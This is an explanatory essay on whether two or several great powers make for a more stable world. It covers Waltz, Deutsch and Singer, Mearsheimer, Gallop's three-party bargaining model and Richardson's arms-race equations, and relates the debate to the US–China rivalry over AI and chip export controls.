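# Bipolar and multipolar stability, and the US–China AI rivalry

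## What polarity and stability mean

In international relations, polarity is the number of great powers in the world. A world with one great power is unipolar, one with two is bipolar, and one with three or more is multipolar. Europe was multipolar for centuries before 1945, the Cold War between the United States and the Soviet Union was bipolar, and the Soviet collapse in 1991 left the United States as the only great power. In 1964, the political scientists Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* that several great powers make for a safer world than two. Kenneth Waltz argued the opposite that year, and scholars still disagree. The debate has become relevant again because China has grown strong enough that many scholars count it as a second great power, and because the United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence.

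Explanations of war based on the number of strong states start from anarchy, the absence of any government above states. A state under attack has no police to call, so it has to keep track of who could hurt it, how badly, and who might help. The number of strong states affects all of this. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz classed even nuclear weapons as a change within the system, not a change of the system, because they altered how some states protect themselves but every state still had to look after itself.

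### What makes a state a great power

A great power, or pole, is a state strong enough to put up a serious fight against the strongest state in the system. Mearsheimer (1990), in *Back to the Future*, similarly requires that the state have a reasonable prospect of defending itself against the leading state by its own efforts. It need not be as strong as the leader. Lind, in *Back to Bipolarity* (2024), found that the great powers of 1820 to 1990 often trailed far behind the leading state of their day, some with only a quarter or a third of its gross domestic product (GDP, the yearly output of an economy). The Soviet Union at its peak had about 44 percent of American GDP, and it kept up a military rivalry with the United States for decades.

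Nuclear weapons make it harder to say which states are great powers. If the United States invaded North Korea, North Korea could inflict ruinous losses on it, yet hardly anyone calls North Korea a great power. In *Unrest Assured* (2011), Monteiro puts such states in a middle category, "major powers", which could plausibly avoid defeat in an all-out defensive war but cannot project force abroad as the leader can. Lind counts a state as a great power only if it has both economic and military weight. In *Jennifer Lind*, an interview with Brian Kot, she explained that China during the Cold War had a lot of military power but a very weak economy, while Britain, France and West Germany were wealthy but did not turn that wealth into great military strength. Only the United States and the Soviet Union had both, which is why the Cold War counts as bipolar.

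Those two were also superpowers, meaning great powers far stronger than the next in rank. A superpower and the states aligned with it form a bloc. Scholars sometimes count the poles of a single region instead of the whole world. Mearsheimer did so for Europe, where the United States could remain a pole only if it could still bring large forces to the Continent.

### Three things that "stability" can mean

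Much of the disagreement since 1964 comes from the word "stability", which has at least three meanings. The first is peace, meaning that great powers do not fight a major war with each other. The second is durability, meaning that the number of great powers stays the same over time. The third is the survival of states, including weak ones, as independent countries.

Deutsch and Singer combined all three in one definition. They called a system stable if it would probably keep its essential characteristics, with no nation becoming dominant, most members surviving and no large-scale war. They also defined stability for a single country, as keeping its independence and territory and staying out of a "war for survival". Mearsheimer's definition is much narrower, the absence of wars and major crises. Monteiro traces how Waltz's definition changed. Waltz combined durability and peaceful adjustment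 in 1964, kept only durability in his 1979 book, and in 1993 called his earlier mixing of peace and stability an error. William Wohlforth, writing about American dominance in 1999, returned to the 1964 version, while Monteiro stopped using the term.

Europe before 1945 was very stable if stability means durability, but not if it means peace between great powers. For some three centuries there were always several great powers, and Waltz (1993), in *The Emerging Structure of International Politics*, observed that it took the Second World War to end that condition. Mearsheimer describes war somewhere on the Continent for much of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, followed by the Napoleonic Wars, the Crimean War, the wars of Italian and German unification, and two world wars that killed some 50 million Europeans. Europe also had long quiet periods, from 1815 to 1853 and from 1871 to 1914,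 each almost as long as the Cold War. Mearsheimer replies that relations among the powers soured towards the end of both periods and that major wars followed.

Some of that durability follows from the definitions. A system of five great powers that loses one is still multipolar, whereas a system of two that loses one is no longer bipolar. Individual powers rose and dropped out over those centuries, but the system stayed multipolar. So even if multipolar systems are durable, that is weak evidence that any given great power, or anyone living in it, was secure.

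Cold War Europe was more peaceful. Mearsheimer counts two minor conflicts there in 45 years, the Soviet intervention in Hungary in 1956 and the war between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus in 1974, which together killed probably no more than 15,000 people. The superpowers never fought each other there. But the bipolar order lasted less than half a century, while the multipolar one lasted much longer.

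Stability in the third sense, the independence of states, can fail in both bipolar and multipolar systems. The Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956 barely registers in a tally of great-power wars, and Hungary survived as a state, but a country has lost much of its independence if a neighbour can decide its government by sending tanks. Mearsheimer acknowledged that Eastern Europeans had suffered greatly under Soviet occupation but left the matter out of his main analysis. For systems with many powers, Deutsch and Singer give the example of Renaissance Italy, where the number of city-states fell from 70 or 80 to 10 between 1300 and 1527.

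If stability means only the absence of war between great powers, a unipolar world is stable by definition, because it has only one great power. This definition leaves out wars between that power and weaker states. By Monteiro's count, the United States was at war for 13 of the first 22 years after 1989, in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq.

### Two kinds of bipolarity

"Bipolar" is also ambiguous. It can describe how power is distributed among states or how states align. Wayman distinguished the two meanings in *Bipolarity and War* (1984), and the distinction makes much of the older debate easier to follow.

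Power bipolarity means that two states hold far more capability than any other. Wayman adds that the two must be hostile, and so far ahead that each can defend itself without relying on allies. Alliance bipolarity, which he calls "cluster" bipolarity, means that most states belong to one of two hostile camps, with few or none in between, however capability is distributed. Either kind can exist without the other, and Wayman found all four combinations in Europe within about fifty years, counting the United States as part of the European system.

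| Europe | Capability | Alignments |
|---|---|---|
| After the First World War, before Hitler's rise | Several great powers | No two fixed camps |
| Second World War | Several great powers | Two camps |
| Early 1950s | Two superpowers | Two camps |
| Early 1970s | Two superpowers | Camps loosening |

During the Second World War, alignments were bipolar but power was multipolar. Almost every important state was on one side or the other, yet Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union needed one another against Germany and its allies, a sign that there were several great powers. In the early 1970s, power was bipolar, with the United States and the Soviet Union still far ahead of everyone else, but the two camps had begun to loosen, a little in the alliances themselves and much more in trade and other economic ties.

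The distinction matters because the two sides of the 1964 debate were partly talking about different things. Waltz's argument depends mostly on capability, meaning what two very strong states can do without help, while Deutsch and Singer's depends more on alignment, meaning whether opponents on one issue can be partners on another. Wayman concluded that both could be right, and his statistics on war point in that direction. A finding about "bipolarity" is therefore hard to use without knowing which kind the researcher measured.

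### How the debate ran

Before 1964, the common view was that a system with several powers was more stable. According to the classical theory of the balance of power, when one state grows too strong, others can combine against it, and more states make more combinations possible. Deutsch and Singer opened their paper by describing the link between more powers and less war as one of the most widely accepted ideas in the field. Morton Kaplan had stated the classical theory more formally in 1957, alongside "loose" and "tight" versions of a two-bloc world.

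The two 1964 papers turned this into an open dispute. Deutsch and Singer defended the older view with a new argument, that more powers mean more cross-cutting ties and less attention to spare for any one rival. In their model, multipolar systems also destroy themselves in the long run, but more slowly than tight bipolar ones. They hoped that the loosening of the blocs in the 1960s might allow time to find something better. Waltz argued in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* that two superpowers make fewer miscalculations and can restrain their allies.

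Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* followed in 1979 and made polarity part of a general theory, usually called neorealism, in which states in similar positions behave in similar ways whatever their governments believe. He later argued that the superpowers illustrated this because, despite their different ideologies, both armed, relied on deterrence, and intervened abroad to prop up friendly governments. After 1979 many scholars came to accept that a major war is less likely with two great powers than with several. The evidence was thin because it came largely from the Cold War, a single case that had not yet ended.

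As the Cold War ended, theorists of polarity had to predict what would follow. Mearsheimer wrote in 1990 that if the superpowers left Central Europe, Europe would have about five major powers: Germany, France, Britain, the Soviet Union and perhaps Italy. He expected the following decades to be less violent than 1900 to 1945 but substantially more prone to violence than the Cold War. In 1993, Waltz expected Japan, Germany and China to become great powers, and he doubted that NATO would survive. He worried less than Mearsheimer about the consequences because he thought nuclear weapons that could survive an attack and be used to retaliate would lower the risk of miscalculation, even among several powers.

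Neither forecast proved very accurate over the next two decades. NATO survived, and no new great power appeared in Europe or Japan. Mearsheimer's forecast was conditional on American forces going home, and some stayed, so its failure is weaker evidence against his theory. Waltz was right that China would rise, though it took longer than the decade or so he expected a new great power to need. Meanwhile, the discussion moved to a case few had prepared for, a world with one great power. Wohlforth argued in 1999 that American dominance would be durable and peaceful because no state could hope to win a contest with the United States. Monteiro replied in 2011 that unipolarity produces its own wars, either between the sole great power and weaker states or among the weaker states themselves.

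China's growth revived the comparison between bipolar and multipolar systems. Lind argues that the world is bipolar again, because China is stronger than the Soviet Union ever was by most of her measures, and no other country has both the economy and the armed forces to qualify. *Polarity in the Context of U.S.-China Competition* concludes that the world is unipolar because of America's global military primacy, though it finds that the American lead in the underlying technology and economy is slight. Motin, in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* (2024), is among those who count Russia as a third power, and he argues that tripolar systems deserve study as a type of their own. Others see a multipolar world in which India and several middle-sized states matter too. Scholars disagree about today's great powers, although Lind remarked to Kot that they mostly agree on those of the past, even without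 an agreed definition.

### Why the question returns with AI

American and Chinese developers lead in AI, so the argument about two powers now applies there too. Both governments already treat AI as part of their rivalry. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. This limits China's access to compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. The United States has sought help from Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, which are all important to the chip supply. Lind, who has studied similar Western controls on exports to the Soviet bloc, told Kot that China still obtains much of what it wants and innovates to make up for what it cannot get, as the Chinese AI company DeepSeek did.

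Some people who think about advanced AI have a larger worry, that the winner of the race could bring about lock-in, in which a set of rulers, institutions or values becomes fixed for a very long time or for good. By Monteiro's definitions, the sole great power in a unipolar world is the strongest state but cannot control everyone, and other states keep real freedom of action. If it could control how all other states behave abroad, the system would no longer be unipolar or anarchic, but a hierarchy with one state on top. The fear is that AI could let a winner reach that position and never lose it. In the debate since 1964, durability has usually counted in a system's favour, but how good an unchangeable order is would depend on who was running it when it became fixed.

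## The case that two great powers are safer

Supporters of bipolarity argue that rivalry between two great powers seldom turns into a major war, because each power knows who its enemy is and neither depends much on anyone else. They still expect the two to distrust each other, arm, and quarrel over places all around the world. In this section, "stability" means peace between great powers, and "bipolarity" means power bipolarity.

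### How two rivals learn caution

Waltz gave four reasons in his 1964 paper, starting with geography. In a world of several great powers, a government can leave a distant crisis to others. With only two, no region is peripheral, because a gain for one looks like a loss for the other and no third power is strong enough to respond. His 1988 essay, *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, illustrates this by comparing two leaders. In 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, could speak of Czechoslovakia as a faraway country about whose people Britons knew nothing. President Truman could not say the same of Korea in 1950, and if Americans knew nothing about Koreans, they had to find out quickly.

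Two rival powers also compete in every field, including weapons, economic growth, technology and political influence. Neither can safely ignore a lead that the other is building, so small shifts tend to draw a response before they become large.

Waltz also counted constant pressure and recurring crises in bipolarity's favour. In his account, a crisis happens when one state resists a change another is trying to make, so a lack of crises may only mean that nobody is resisting. During the early Cold War, resistance came quickly. Communist guerrillas in Greece prompted the Truman Doctrine, an American promise of help to governments under communist pressure. Tighter Soviet control of Eastern Europe prompted the Marshall Plan and the North Atlantic Treaty, and plans for a West German government prompted the Soviet blockade of Berlin. Waltz thought this rivalry had made two inexperienced and famously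 impulsive countries wary and patient in the cases that mattered most.

Learning from crises is dangerous, though. If each crisis carried a 2 percent chance of major war, the chance of war over twenty crises would be about one in three. Frequent crises make the world safer only if the two powers learn fast enough to lower the risk of war in each new crisis.

Waltz's remaining reason was the preponderance of the United States and the Soviet Union, which were so far ahead of everyone else that they could absorb losses that would once have ruined a great power. China, the world's most populous country, joined the Soviet side after 1949 and broke with it about a decade later, but neither change upset the balance between the two superpowers.

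This is hard to reconcile with the claim that no region is peripheral. If the United States could lose China without losing the balance, it is unclear why it had to fight for Korea. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, tried to resolve this tension in Waltz's favour. They argued that a superpower should intervene in minor places only in proportion to the power at stake there, which is always small in a bipolar world. They attributed interventions that broke this rule to domestic politics and mistaken ideas. This makes the theory consistent, but it also means that the real superpowers behaved less sensibly than they should have according to the theory.

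### Allies that matter too much

In his 1979 book, Waltz put more weight on what a great power can do for itself. A state can answer a threat by building up its own strength or by finding allies. Two superpowers rely mostly on their own efforts, because no ally could add enough to make up for a failure at home. Several great powers of similar size must also rely on one another, and a government knows much more about its own army than about what another government will do in a war.

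Waltz, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, added that it is hard to judge how strong a coalition is or whether it will hold together. The number of possible line-ups also grows quickly with the number of great powers. Two can oppose each other in only one way, while five can form two opposing sides in 90 ways if some are free to stay neutral. Most of those line-ups are implausible at any moment, but a government planning a war has to guess which of the plausible ones it will face.

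Dependence on allies can go wrong in two opposite ways. In chain-ganging, a state follows a reckless ally into war because it could not survive the ally's defeat. In buck-passing, a state leaves others to stop an aggressor. Waltz cited the First World War as an example of chain-ganging and the lead-up to the Second as an example of buck-passing.

In 1914, Germany could not let Austria-Hungary collapse, because Germany would have been left alone in the middle of Europe. Russia could not let Germany defeat France. The partners in each alliance were roughly equal in weight, so any of them could draw the others into a war but could not control them. Waltz contrasted this with the Suez crisis of 1956, when Britain and France attacked Egypt and presented the United States with a fait accompli, much as Austria-Hungary had done to Germany. The United States refused to back them and put heavy financial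 pressure on Britain. It could do this because they needed American protection far more than it needed theirs.

He argued that the freedom to change partners paradoxically limits a state's choice of strategy, because the state has to please both the partners it has and the ones it hopes to win. When the two camps are fixed, their leaders can plan with the main opponent in mind and worry less about their followers.

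Waltz did not explain why multipolar Europe produced chain-ganging in 1914 but buck-passing in the 1930s. Christensen and Snyder objected that a theory that fits both a policy and its opposite is not much use for predicting what a state will do. They proposed that the difference lay in whether governments believed attack or defence had the advantage. A government that expects attackers to win quickly may fear losing an ally within weeks, so it has to help at once and with everything it has. A government that expects defenders to hold can wait while others wear the aggressor down.

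The evidence for 1914 fits this well. In 1910, Russian staff officers did not want to attack Germany until their army had fully mobilised, even if that left France fighting alone for two weeks. After about 1911, they came to expect that the war in the west would be decided quickly and feared that France would lose. So in August 1914 Russia invaded East Prussia before its troops and supply trains were ready, and the Germans encircled and destroyed a Russian army of about 100,000 men at Tannenberg. France had become just as committed to Russia. During a Balkan crisis in 1912, the French war minister complained to a Russian attaché that Russia was responding too weakly to Austria. Britain, protected by the English Channel, felt less exposed and initially limited its contribution to about four divisions.

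By the 1930s, the trench warfare of 1914–18 had convinced most governments that attacking was slow and costly. Stalin expected France and Britain to hold out for a long time, so he saw no need to help them, and the fall of France in 1940 astonished him. France had an excellent opportunity to fight Germany in September 1938. Hitler would have needed most of his army to defeat Czechoslovakia's 34 divisions, leaving only eight German divisions in the west, behind a fortified line that was 5 percent complete. But Britain offered no help, and France did nothing. A year later, after Britain had promised to help, France went to war against 35 divisions in the west and a line that had grown from 517 bunkers to 11,283.

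Some of this evidence fits the theory less neatly. In 1938 the French chief of staff, Maurice Gamelin, warned French politicians that attacking Germany would be another Somme, but he told Chamberlain that a joint attack would surely succeed. He seems to have chosen his military estimates to suit a policy, rather than basing the policy on the estimates. Christensen and Snyder acknowledge this, though they also think the French really did expect to hold with British help.

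Christensen and Snyder also place some of the blame on governments' misjudgements of warfare rather than on the number of powers. Governments overrated attack in 1914, when machine guns and trenches favoured the defender, and underrated it in the late 1930s, when tanks had made rapid conquest possible. On this account, a multipolar system is most dangerous when its governments misunderstand the weapons of their day. Christensen and Snyder still agree with Waltz that two superpowers have no structural reason to chain themselves to allies or to pass the buck, but they support this claim with logic rather than cases, since both of their case studies come from multipolar Europe. Richey (2020) applied their theory to America's Asian allies in *Buck-passing, Chain-ganging and Alliances in the Multipolar Indo-Asia-Pacific* and expected the rivalry between the United States and China to leave those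 allies less room to hedge between the two.

### More enemies and more mistakes

In 1990 Mearsheimer reached the same conclusion as Waltz, but he began by counting the pairs of states that might fight. Two great powers make one pair, while five make ten. Smaller states add more pairs in a multipolar system, because they can stay unaligned and fight the great powers or each other. In a bipolar system, the two superpowers usually pull them into one camp or the other.

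He counted six serious hostile relationships among seven states before the First World War, and thirteen among twelve states before the Second. Germany was involved in six of the thirteen. Any one of these relationships could have started a war, and the states' interests overlapped so much that a war between two of them was likely to spread.

Counting pairs shows how many ways a war could start, but not how likely each one is. One bitter rivalry between two superpowers could be more dangerous than ten mild ones. Deutsch and Singer concluded from the same growth in the number of pairs that having more great powers is safer.

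Mearsheimer also argues that unequal power tempts strong states to aggression, and that such inequality is more common in multipolar systems. Two states can gang up on a third, or a strong state can bully a weak one that has no firm protector. Germany did both in 1938 and 1939. It bullied Austria into surrender and Czechoslovakia into giving up the Sudetenland, carved up the rest of Czechoslovakia with Poland and Hungary, and then joined the Soviet Union against Poland. Each success made Germany harder to deter. In a bipolar world, neither superpower can gang up with another great power, because the only other one is its enemy. By the same logic, a system of three great powers is especially risky, because if two combine, the third has no great power left to turn to.

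States can combine to stop an aggressor, but Mearsheimer gives several reasons why they often do so too late. Some hope that others will stop the aggressor for them, some hope that two rivals will exhaust each other, and some do not realise they are targets until the aggressor has already won a few victories. Diplomacy takes time, which gives the aggressor a reason to strike before the coalition is ready. Geography can also make it hard to help a victim. In 1938 the Soviet Union had no common border with Czechoslovakia and could not easily have sent an army there.

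With only two great powers, the weaker one has no great-power ally to rely on, so it has to build up its own forces. Mearsheimer therefore expects bipolar rivals to become more equal over time, and he thinks equality makes war less tempting. The Soviet Union fits this pattern, since it kept a rough military balance in Europe despite having a much smaller economy than the United States.

His last argument is that states are less likely to miscalculate when there are only two great powers. In 1914, German leaders were unsure whether Britain would fight. In 1939, Hitler hoped that Britain and France would let him have Poland. Both times, Germany failed to foresee that the United States would eventually join the war against it. Two rivals that face each other for decades have less doubt about who will oppose them, and they can work out rules. The superpowers reached understandings over Berlin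 and Austria, tolerated each other's spy satellites, agreed on how their navies should behave at sea, and came to rule out secretly moving large nuclear forces close to the other side. Europe had several serious crises before 1963 and none between then and 1990. In a multipolar system, enemies may become allies, and states then have to work out new rules.

Mearsheimer acknowledged that he had not proved any of this from history. He knew of no study that settled the question, and Europe before 1945 offered no two-power period to compare with the Cold War. In older two-power systems, Athens fought Sparta and Rome fought Carthage, but he thought the records too patchy to count for much. He rested his case mainly on deduction.

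In a more recent count, reported by India's World, Mearsheimer found nine great-power wars between 1800 and 1945, or about one every sixteen years. At that rate, a period as long as the Cold War would have had about three, but the superpowers fought none. If wars occurred at random at that rate, a period that long would pass without one about one time in seventeen. The contrast suggests that bipolarity is safer, but nuclear weapons arrived at the same time and could explain it just as well.

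### Whether three parties can always strike a deal

Most of these arguments depend on someone making a mistake. *More dangerous than dyads* (Gallop, 2016) found that having more than two powers creates a danger of war even if every government is perfectly informed.

Gallop started from the bargaining model of war, a standard theory in political science. War is expensive, so two states that know how a war would probably turn out can both do better by agreeing on something close to that result. In this model, two states go to war only if something stops them from reaching a deal, such as a false belief about the other side's strength or a promise that nobody can trust. Gallop removed both problems from the model and added a third state.

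The model treats a dispute as a choice of policy along a line. Each state has a favourite point on the line and loses more the further the final policy is from it. Someone proposes a settlement that would avoid war, if one exists. Each state then accepts it or attacks one of the others. If only two states are fighting, the third can join or stay out. A state's chance of winning equals its share of the combined strength of the states in the war. The winner sets the policy at its favourite point, and every state that fought suffers losses from the war.

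In one example, three equally strong states have favourite policies at 0, 0.5 and 1, and each has a war cost of 0.05. If only the two outer states were present, a war would give each an even chance of getting its favourite policy and an even chance of getting the other's, which is 1 away. Each would lose 0.5 on average, or 0.55 with the cost of war. The first state would therefore accept any policy up to 0.55 and the third any policy down to 0.45, so they could settle anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55.

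With the middle state added, the first state can attack it instead. If the first state loses that war, the policy ends up at 0.5 rather than 1, so its average loss is only 0.25, or 0.30 with the cost of war. It will therefore no longer accept anything above 0.30. By the same reasoning, the third state will accept nothing below 0.70, so there is no settlement that all three states would accept.

That gap exists only if the third state would stand aside while the other two fight. In this example, it would join a war between the first and middle states, because doing so would cut its average loss from 0.75 to 0.50 at a cost of only 0.05. The first state expects this and knows that a three-way war would leave it 0.55 worse off on average. It therefore goes back to accepting anything up to 0.55, and the range from 0.45 to 0.55 is acceptable to all three states again.

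| Situation | Most the first state accepts | Least the third state accepts | Settlements that suit everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer states alone | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Three states, outsider stays out | 0.30 | 0.70 | None |
| Three states, outsider joins | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 to 0.55 |

So a third party can make a deal impossible, but the threat that it will join the fighting can make one possible again. In Gallop's view of the Taiwan Strait, China might prefer a war with Taiwan alone to any policy that both Taiwan and the United States would accept, but it expects the United States to step in.

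The threat does not always work. In one of Gallop's examples, the outer states are equally strong, and the middle state is three times as strong as either and has its favourite policy at 0.1, close to the first state's. War reduces each outer state's payoff by 0.1 and the middle state's by 0.5. The first state does not much mind a war in which all three fight, because the most likely winner, the middle state, wants almost the same policy. The first state therefore accepts nothing above 0.36. The third state would rather attack the first than accept anything below 0.40, since it knows that the middle state would lose too much by joining. No policy satisfies both, so war is certain even though no state has misjudged anything. Without the middle state, the other two could have settled anywhere from 0.40 to 0.60.

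Gallop ran the model for 6,888,000 combinations of costs, strengths and preferences, and 75,051 of them, about 1.1 percent, led to war. War was more common when the three states wanted very different things. It was less common when their strengths were unequal, which goes against Mearsheimer's view that equality is safer.

Gallop also cites figures on real disputes in which states threatened or used force. About 2 percent of those with two parties became wars, compared with 15 percent of those with more than two and about 10 percent of those with exactly three. The difference does not show that extra parties cause wars. Serious disputes attract more states, and some may join because war is already likely.

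The result also depends on what the states are arguing about. It holds for a policy that all three have to live with, such as whether Iran has a nuclear programme, but not for goods that can be divided, such as territory or money, because there is always some division that all three prefer to war. For example, Prussia, Austria and Russia could each take a piece of Poland.

The model also doesn't fully match the debate about polarity, because it is based on the number of parties to a dispute, and many disputes in a bipolar world have three or more. One of Gallop's examples of a war that deterrence failed to prevent is Israel's invasion of Lebanon in 1982, during the Cold War, when Israel and Syria wanted incompatible governments there. His model supports the case for two great powers only where the superpowers can settle a matter between themselves and make their allies accept it.

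### What the rivalry costs

Waltz thought bipolarity had drawbacks. In his 1988 essay, he wrote that two great powers are bound to fear each other, distrust each other's motives and interpret each other's defensive measures as preparations for attack. He thought it pointless to ask whether the Americans or the Soviets had started the Cold War, because the structure of world politics had produced it and would keep it going. On this view, a bipolar world has a permanent cold war instead of occasional hot wars.

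Two powers that watch everything will also overreact. Waltz judged overreaction "the lesser evil" compared with miscalculation, the typical fault of multipolar systems. At worst, he wrote, overreaction wastes money on unnecessary arms and may lead to limited wars. Miscalculation can let a threat grow until the great powers have to fight each other.

The limited wars of the Cold War included those in Korea and Vietnam, which together killed millions of people. Waltz's ranking makes sense if the aim is to avoid a third world war, but that would have been little comfort to people in those two countries. He was also not entirely consistent about the wasted money. In the same essay he called it a puzzle that both superpowers kept adding nuclear weapons they did not need, and he said the explanation lay inside the two countries. If so, some of the overspending came from American and Soviet politics,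 and a different pair of powers might spend less or more.

The weakest part of the argument is its claim about the worst that overreaction can do. A government that overreacts in a crisis could push its rival into a major war, and two powers that respond to everything will have many crises. Waltz answered that bipolarity corrects itself, because two states that face each other alone can see clearly how dangerous recklessness would be. But he doubted that this was enough on its own. Given how deeply the superpowers distrusted each other, he thought that one of their crises might well have led to war in an earlier age, and he gave nuclear weapons much of the credit for preventing it.

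## The case that several great powers are safer

Deutsch and Singer argued that several great powers would be safer than two because each would have less attention to spare for any one rival and more reasons to stay on good terms with the others. A superpower with only one serious rival can watch that rival all the time. They thought this was dangerous because each side comes to see the other as the enemy in every quarrel, while Waltz thought it made both sides careful.

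In this section, "stability" means peace between great powers, except in the discussion of balancing, where it means durability. Researchers who study arms races also use "stable" in a mathematical sense, which comes up below.

### Less attention for each rival

A world of n great powers contains n(n−1)/2 pairs. Each government has a limited number of diplomats and analysts, and limited time for foreign affairs. If it divides its attention evenly among the other great powers, each receives 1/(n−1) of it.

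| Great powers | Pairs | Average attention per rival |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 25% |
| 8 | 28 | 14% |

Deutsch and Singer assumed that a country must give another some minimum share of its attention before moving towards armed conflict with it. With more great powers, each gets a smaller share on average, so fewer rivalries should reach that minimum.

The number of powers needed depends on the attention threshold. If it were 20 percent, an even split would fall below it only with at least seven great powers. If it were 10 percent, it would take at least twelve, and even in 1914 there were only about eight, counting the United States and Japan. Governments also don't divide their attention evenly. France before 1914 worried far more about Germany than about Japan, so a government can have one or two very intense rivalries even if its average attention per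 rival is low.

Mearsheimer used the same count of pairs to argue that more great powers mean more chances of war. Which conclusion follows depends on how quickly the risk of war in each pair falls as its members give each other less attention, as a rough calculation (not a published result) shows. If the risk is proportional to attention, each of the ten pairs among five powers has a quarter of the risk of a single pair in a two-power world, so the total risk is 2.5 times as high as with two powers. With eight powers it is four times as high. If halving the attention instead cuts the risk to a quarter, the total is about 38 percent lower with five powers than with two, and about 43 percent lower with eight.

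So Deutsch and Singer's argument requires risk to fall faster than attention does. Their threshold is an extreme version of this, since a rivalry below it carries hardly any risk. The threshold is a reasonable guess about how conflicts escalate, but they did not derive it from evidence about wars.

In their model, multipolar systems eventually destroy themselves. One plausible reason is that a war can eliminate a great power in a few years, while a new one usually takes decades to grow. As the number of powers falls, each survivor can give more attention to each of the others, and the system gradually becomes more like one with two powers.

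They hoped a looser world would provide more time, but only if governments slowed or controlled the spread of nuclear weapons. They noted that their argument left out radical changes in weapons, including a build-up of weapons of mass destruction to very high levels. This is a large omission. If one war could kill hundreds of millions of people, a system with more but smaller wars is no longer an obvious improvement, because any of them might turn nuclear.

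### Opponents who are also partners

Deutsch and Singer also argue that cross-cutting ties restrain conflict. In a world of two camps, the same states face each other on every issue. With more independent powers, a state's opponent on trade may be its partner on a border dispute, which gives the state a reason to keep either quarrel from escalating. Haas (1970), in *International Subsystems*, called this the "interaction opportunity" hypothesis because more powers create more opportunities for such ties.

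Wayman describes two ways this could keep the peace. One is through states that have tolerable relations with both sides. They can offer a neutral meeting place, as France did when the United States and North Vietnam met in Paris in 1968. They can propose terms that neither side could accept from its enemy or, more rarely, decide the dispute themselves. If there are many of them, they also make diplomacy in general more moderate.

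Shared enemies can also give states that are otherwise at odds something to agree on. Egypt and Saudi Arabia fought each other in Yemen in the 1960s, but both were hostile to Israel. The United States and Saudi Arabia disagreed about Israel, but both wanted to keep radical socialism out of the Arab world.

Cross-cutting ties can also make conflicts worse. A state that is losing on one issue has an incentive to inflame another that divides its opponents. Many Arabs disliked Soviet communism, so the Soviet Union won friends among the more militant Arab governments by arming them against Israel. Saudi Arabia's monarchy, which felt threatened by Arab radicals, could protect itself by paying for the struggle against Israel. In both cases, a tie between two parties made war with a third more likely.

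All of these examples come from the Cold War, when there were only two superpowers, so cross-cutting ties are mainly an argument against alliance bipolarity. They count against power bipolarity only if having two superpowers tends to pull other countries into two camps and having several great powers does not. But by 1914 the great powers had formed two camps without any superpower to force them.

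### Richardson's arms race

Deutsch and Singer thought that divided attention would also make arms races less likely to escalate. They had in mind the work of Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who drove ambulances in France during the First World War and began writing equations about the causes of war while he was there. His best-known model describes two countries with arms levels x and y:

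dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of each equation is how fast a country's arms are growing. Smith describes three things that affect it in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (2020). A country arms in reaction to the other side's weapons, with strength k or l. It holds back because its own weapons are expensive, an effect Richardson called fatigue, with strength a or b. It also has a constant grievance, g or h, which makes it arm or disarm regardless of either side's weapons.

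Two identical countries are in an arms race. Each year, each adds 20 weapons for every 100 the other has, cuts 30 for every 100 of its own, and adds another 10 out of grievance. If both have 100 weapons, these changes cancel out. If both reach 120, each cuts two the following year, and they drift back towards 100. Richardson would call this race stable, meaning that it returns to a settled level after a disturbance.

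If the reaction rises from 20 to 35, each side adds 15 weapons a year when it has 100 and 20 a year when it has 200. The buildup keeps accelerating and never levels off.

The general condition for stability between two countries is that ab must be larger than kl. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, describe this as economic self-restraint outweighing mutual fear. If the two countries are identical, a must be larger than k.

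A stable arms race doesn't guarantee peace, because two countries can fight with a constant number of weapons. A runaway race could also end in bankruptcy instead of war. Richardson himself said the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

### Does dividing attention slow the race?

The equations make it possible to test Deutsch and Singer's claim. The calculation that follows is a worked check, not a published finding.

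Suppose there are n identical great powers, and each divides its reaction k evenly among the other n−1. Each then reacts to any one rival with strength k/(n−1). But it has n−1 rivals, all with the same amount of arms, so its total reaction is (n−1) × k/(n−1), which is just k. As long as they arm in step, every country's arms follow

dx/dt = (k − a)x + g

whether there are two powers or twenty. The race runs away whenever k is larger than a. With a reaction of 35 and a restraint of 30, five powers that split their attention four ways arm just as fast as two that watch only each other.

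More powers make the race worse if each country reacts fully to every rival instead of splitting its reaction among them. With n countries, each one's total reaction is then (n−1)k, where k is its reaction to a single rival. Two countries with a reaction of 20 and a restraint of 30 reach a stable level of arms. If a third country like them joins, each has a total reaction of 40, and the race escalates without limit. Smith makes the general point that three countries can be unstable together even when every pair of them is stable. Before the First World War, Britain aimed to have a navy as large as the next two combined. Under that rule, it needed a new ship for each one that either rival added, so having a second rival did not weaken its response to the first.

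Divided attention slows an arms race only if some of that attention goes to states that are not rivals. Suppose each of the five powers still divides its attention four ways, but sees only two of the others as threats and doesn't arm against the other two. Its total reaction falls from 35 to 17.5, well below its restraint of 30, and each power settles at 80 weapons.

The argument again depends on cross-cutting ties. Several great powers arm less if some of them are friends, or at least indifferent to one another, and if they don't respond by concentrating all their attention on their remaining enemies. Deutsch and Singer's threshold could also make the claim hold, because a government would not react to rivals that received less than a certain level of its attention, but Richardson's equations contain no such threshold.

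Dresselhaus (2022), in *Modeling a Multipolar Arms Race*, extended Richardson's model to several powers and found some stable races that become unstable when only two of the powers remain. This supports Deutsch and Singer's case by showing that extra powers can calm a race. But if reactions are fixed, extra powers cannot have this effect when every state responds to others' arming only by arming more. The calming effect presumably comes from states that arm less when another arms more, as a country might when its ally builds up.

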